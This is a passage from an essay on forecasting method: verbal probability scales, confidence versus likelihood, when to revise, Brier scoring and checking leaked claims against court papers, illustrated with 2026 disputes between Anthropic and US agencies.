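Both scales lose information. On 12 March the Metaculus forecaster gave a 43% chance that Anthropic would still be designated on 1 May, and the community gave 50%. Under the directive, the first is "unlikely" and the second "roughly even", though they are only 7 points apart, while 23% and 43% are both "unlikely".

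A former US analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* for using only four bands, because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five points and analysts rarely use the seven-band scale anyway. Rounding to the nearest 5% avoids distinctions nobody can defend, such as 43% against 44%, and worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0006. But replacing 43% with 32.5%, the midpoint of "unlikely", worsens it by 0.011 if 43% was right.

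Readers also interpret probability phrases differently from their official meanings. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the directive's by 32% on average. Adding the numbers in brackets after each phrase raised the overlap to 66%. Showing readers the scale through a link or a pop-up made little difference.

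*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports a later experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale. Numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and both worked better than words alone. A forecast note can therefore give its probabilities as numbers alone.

A chatbot asked to summarise a forecast may replace its percentages with phrases such as "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 language models interpret 11 such phrases. The models generally assigned them higher probabilities than people do, and "possible" produced the most varied answers. If one model summarises 11% as "unlikely", a second could interpret that as a much higher figure.

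Vague dates cause the same trouble. In a CIA survey of intelligence analysts and policy officials, 19% took "the next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four years, and 34% two to five years. A forecast that a lab and an agency will settle "soon" can't be scored.

### Confidence and likelihood

Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

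According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, the confusion has continued. The directive doesn't define the levels, agencies apply different criteria, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also treats combining "almost certainly" with "low confidence" as nonsense, since weak evidence can't support near certainty. That is right when the estimate rests on reports about the case, but a strong base rate can justify a probability of 2% with hardly any inside information.

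A forecaster can avoid the undefined labels by giving the range of probabilities that other reasonable assumptions produce. For the designation question on 12 March, two defensible views about the D.C. Circuit led to 47% and 73%, so any single figure deserved low confidence.

The range of plausible estimates can change a decision. Suppose a firm depends on a suspended model. A substitute costs 20 units, and without one the firm will lose 50 if the ban outlasts the deadline. It should buy if the chance of the ban lasting that long is above 40%, so an estimate of 45% favours buying. But if reasonable assumptions give anything from 26% to 61%, and a better-sourced report may arrive tomorrow, waiting a day could be wiser. If they give 43% to 47%, the firm has little to gain by waiting.

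### A sample note

This note shows how a forecaster could have reported the estimate for Claude Fable 5 after the Axios story of 27 June, using the likelihood ratio of 4 worked out earlier. The figures for future events are rough judgements.

*27 June 2026, evening. There is a 55% chance that the Commerce Department will lift its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 by the end of Saturday 4 July, Washington time, up from 25% this morning. A Commerce letter or an Anthropic announcement will settle the question, and access for approved organisations only does not count. The increase comes from one Axios story, which cites an unnamed source close to the situation; the 25% already included Friday's letter on Mythos 5. Confidence is low, because nobody has confirmed the story and two agencies have not approved the model. Other reasonable readings of the story give 39% to 74%. Approval by the Pentagon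 or the National Security Agency would raise the estimate to about 75%. An official statement that the review will run past 4 July would lower it to about 10%. More stories from the same source would barely change it. With no news, it will fall to about 20% by Thursday evening. Next review: Monday.*

ODNI also asks analysts to say how a judgement differs from their previous one and, where appropriate, which developments would change it. Writing those developments down in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

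Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, so the 55% forecast has a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.56 for that morning's 25%. This one result doesn't show that 4 was the right ratio, because any reading that raised the estimate would have improved the score.

### When to revise

How far to revise depends on what has arrived. The table suggests a routine.

| New information | Response | Example from 2026 |
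|---|---|---|
| Court ruling or signed order | Recalculate every route to the outcome | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation |
| Sworn filing or released email | Revise for the new facts, and ask what the filing side left out | Michael's "very close" email |
| Official step short of a decision | Revise moderately | Pentagon calls Boeing and Lockheed |
| Leak from a new source | Apply its likelihood ratio once | Axios on the return of Fable 5 |
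| Repeat of an earlier leak | Revise little or not at all | Other outlets' versions of that story |
| No news | Lower the chance that something will happen by the deadline | Pentagon deal by 30 June |

The last row needs some arithmetic. Suppose a deal has a 30% chance of happening within 90 days, at a constant daily rate. If there is still no deal, the chance of one by the deadline falls to 21% after 30 days, 11% after 60 days, and under 4% with nine days left. If the question is whether a ban will still stand on a certain date, the estimate rises with each day the ban stays in place.

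*What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a long run of revisions in one direction is normal for questions with a deadline and doesn't by itself mean the first estimate was wrong. In its example, the estimated chance of a deal starts at 30%. There is an 11% chance that a deal comes in the first 30 days and the estimate jumps to 100%, and an 89% chance that no deal comes and it drifts down to 21%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still about 30%. The estimate should not drift down steadily when a hearing or an ultimatum concentrates the chance of a deal on particular days.

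The best evidence on the size of revisions comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 participants and 481 questions about world events. Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. These scores are half the published ones, which use a scale from 0 to 2. Superforecasters, from the top 2%, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. The other forecasters typically made two and changed them by 20 points.

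Deliberately shrinking each revision is a mistake, though. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with smaller revisions, accuracy fell, with a loss of up to 4% when revisions were 30% smaller. Making them 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. Small revisions were mostly a sign that the forecaster's first estimate had been good. They also warn that the pattern may not hold where information comes in a few decisive steps, as in clinical drug trials.

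Forecasts of court disputes can also barely move after one ruling and jump after the next. With the forecaster's 12 March inputs, the hand calculation gave a 38% chance that Anthropic would still be designated on 1 May. Lin's injunction of 26 March looked like a big win for the company, but it left the section 4713 designation in place, so the outcome now depended on the D.C. Circuit. With a 70% chance of relief there, a 22% risk of a stay and an 8% chance of withdrawal, the designation had a 37% chance of surviving, almost unchanged. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused relief. Only a withdrawal was then likely to end the designation in time, so the estimate should have jumped above 90% that day.

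### Scoring the forecast of 12 March

If the Metaculus question resolved "yes", as it should have, the scores are:

| Forecast | Chance of "yes" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded first model | 14% | 0.74 |
| Forecaster's lowest estimate after blending with the community's | 23% | 0.59 |
| Published forecast | 43% | 0.325 |
| Metaculus community | 50% | 0.25 |

The community beat the published forecast, but this is very weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the true chance had been 43%, the 50% forecast would still have scored better 43% of the time. The better forecaster's average advantage would be only 0.005 per question, while luck would move the difference between their scores by about 0.07 each time. It would take roughly 800 similar, independent questions to tell reliably which forecaster was better.

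A larger gap between two forecasts takes fewer questions to detect. If the true chances had been 14%, about 15 such questions would usually be enough to show that 14% was better than 50%. In this case the forecaster didn't need to wait for more outcomes, because they found the legal mistake behind the 14%. Checking the reasoning is the only quick test when a forecaster has a single outcome.

Scoring each step gives the forecaster more feedback than scoring only the final answer. The 83% for relief in California scores 0.03, the 8% for a withdrawal 0.01, the 45% for an order covering both designations 0.20, and the 70% for relief from the D.C. Circuit 0.49. The 85% for an emergency stay request was the worst miss, at 0.72, though it mattered less to the result than the D.C. Circuit estimate.

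A forecast that changes over time needs an average of its daily scores, which the tournament used. Someone who moved from 43% to 92% on 8 April would have averaged 0.18 over the 50 days, compared with 0.325 for someone who stayed at 43%. Without daily averaging, a forecaster could score well by waiting until the answer was obvious.

### Scoring intelligence forecasts

A Canadian government intelligence unit has shown that routine scoring is possible. From 2005 to 2011, its analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached numbers to the forecasts in their internal drafts, but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had outside experts determine the outcomes.

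Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by analysts and found an average Brier score of 0.074, with 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. Using the overall frequency as the forecast for every event would have given a worse score of 0.24. The analysts were too cautious, so making their probabilities more extreme, such as changing 75% to 90%, cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 points to 5. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own record before making the same adjustment.

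The experts couldn't clearly judge whether about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had come true, usually because the wording was too loose. The main result leaves these out, and including them with partial credit raised the average score to 0.090. The analysts also wrote "could" or "might" without a number in about 16% of their forecasts. Counting those as 50% forecasts gave an average score of 0.097, which is still good.

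Some of the forecasts may have been easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 after translating their probability words into numbers. These were also well calibrated but too cautious. They found that easy topics did not explain the results, and that the reports' most prominent judgements were as accurate as the rest.

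Turning a forecast's words into probabilities afterwards is risky when readers have to guess what the words mean. In the study of the US agencies' internal market, Mandel found that the five readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. Forecasters avoid this by writing down a number at the start.

### Checking leaked claims against court papers

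Forecasters can score the leaks as well as their own estimates. To do this, they need to log each claim's date, outlet, reporter, exact attribution, earliest known source and type, along with the probability they gave it. When court papers appear, the reviewer adds the document that bears on the claim and scores the claim's accuracy separately from the outcome of the conflict.

The log needs more than one review. In the Pentagon dispute, the useful court papers appeared between March and September, so a reviewer who closed the log in April would have missed most of the evidence. It also helps to have a second person score some of the claims without seeing the first person's scores. Mandel and Barnes had two experts score the same 50 forecasts, and the experts agreed on 90% of them.

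The reviewer should decide how to treat unclear results before starting, because otherwise an outlet's admirers or critics could choose the method that gives the score they want. Of the twelve leaked claims about the Pentagon dispute scored earlier, five held up, four partly held up and three remain unresolved. Counting only full successes gives a record of 42%. Giving 0.75 for "partly" and 0.5 for "unresolved", as the Canadian study did in its check on ambiguous forecasts, gives 79%. Dropping the seven unclear claims gives 100%.

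Seven of the twelve claims had unclear outcomes, compared with about a fifth of the Canadian forecasts. This is partly because some claims came from leaks about mood and motive, which court papers rarely confirm or refute. A reviewer will learn more from claims with a named action and a date.

A track record for each attribution also takes a long time to build. Three of the twelve claims were attributed to a "senior administration official", and of these one held up, one held up partly and one is unresolved. In the next dispute, the same label may refer to different people. It makes sense to sort claims by type first, since threats and reports of progress had clearly different records, and to split the results by outlet or attribution only after many more cases.

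Court papers also exist only for disputes that reach court, so they miss cases where a lab gives in quietly or an agency drops a threat after a phone call. They therefore overrepresent disputes in which someone carried out a threat, and the forecaster should be cautious about using them to predict the outcome of a dispute that is still in private talks.
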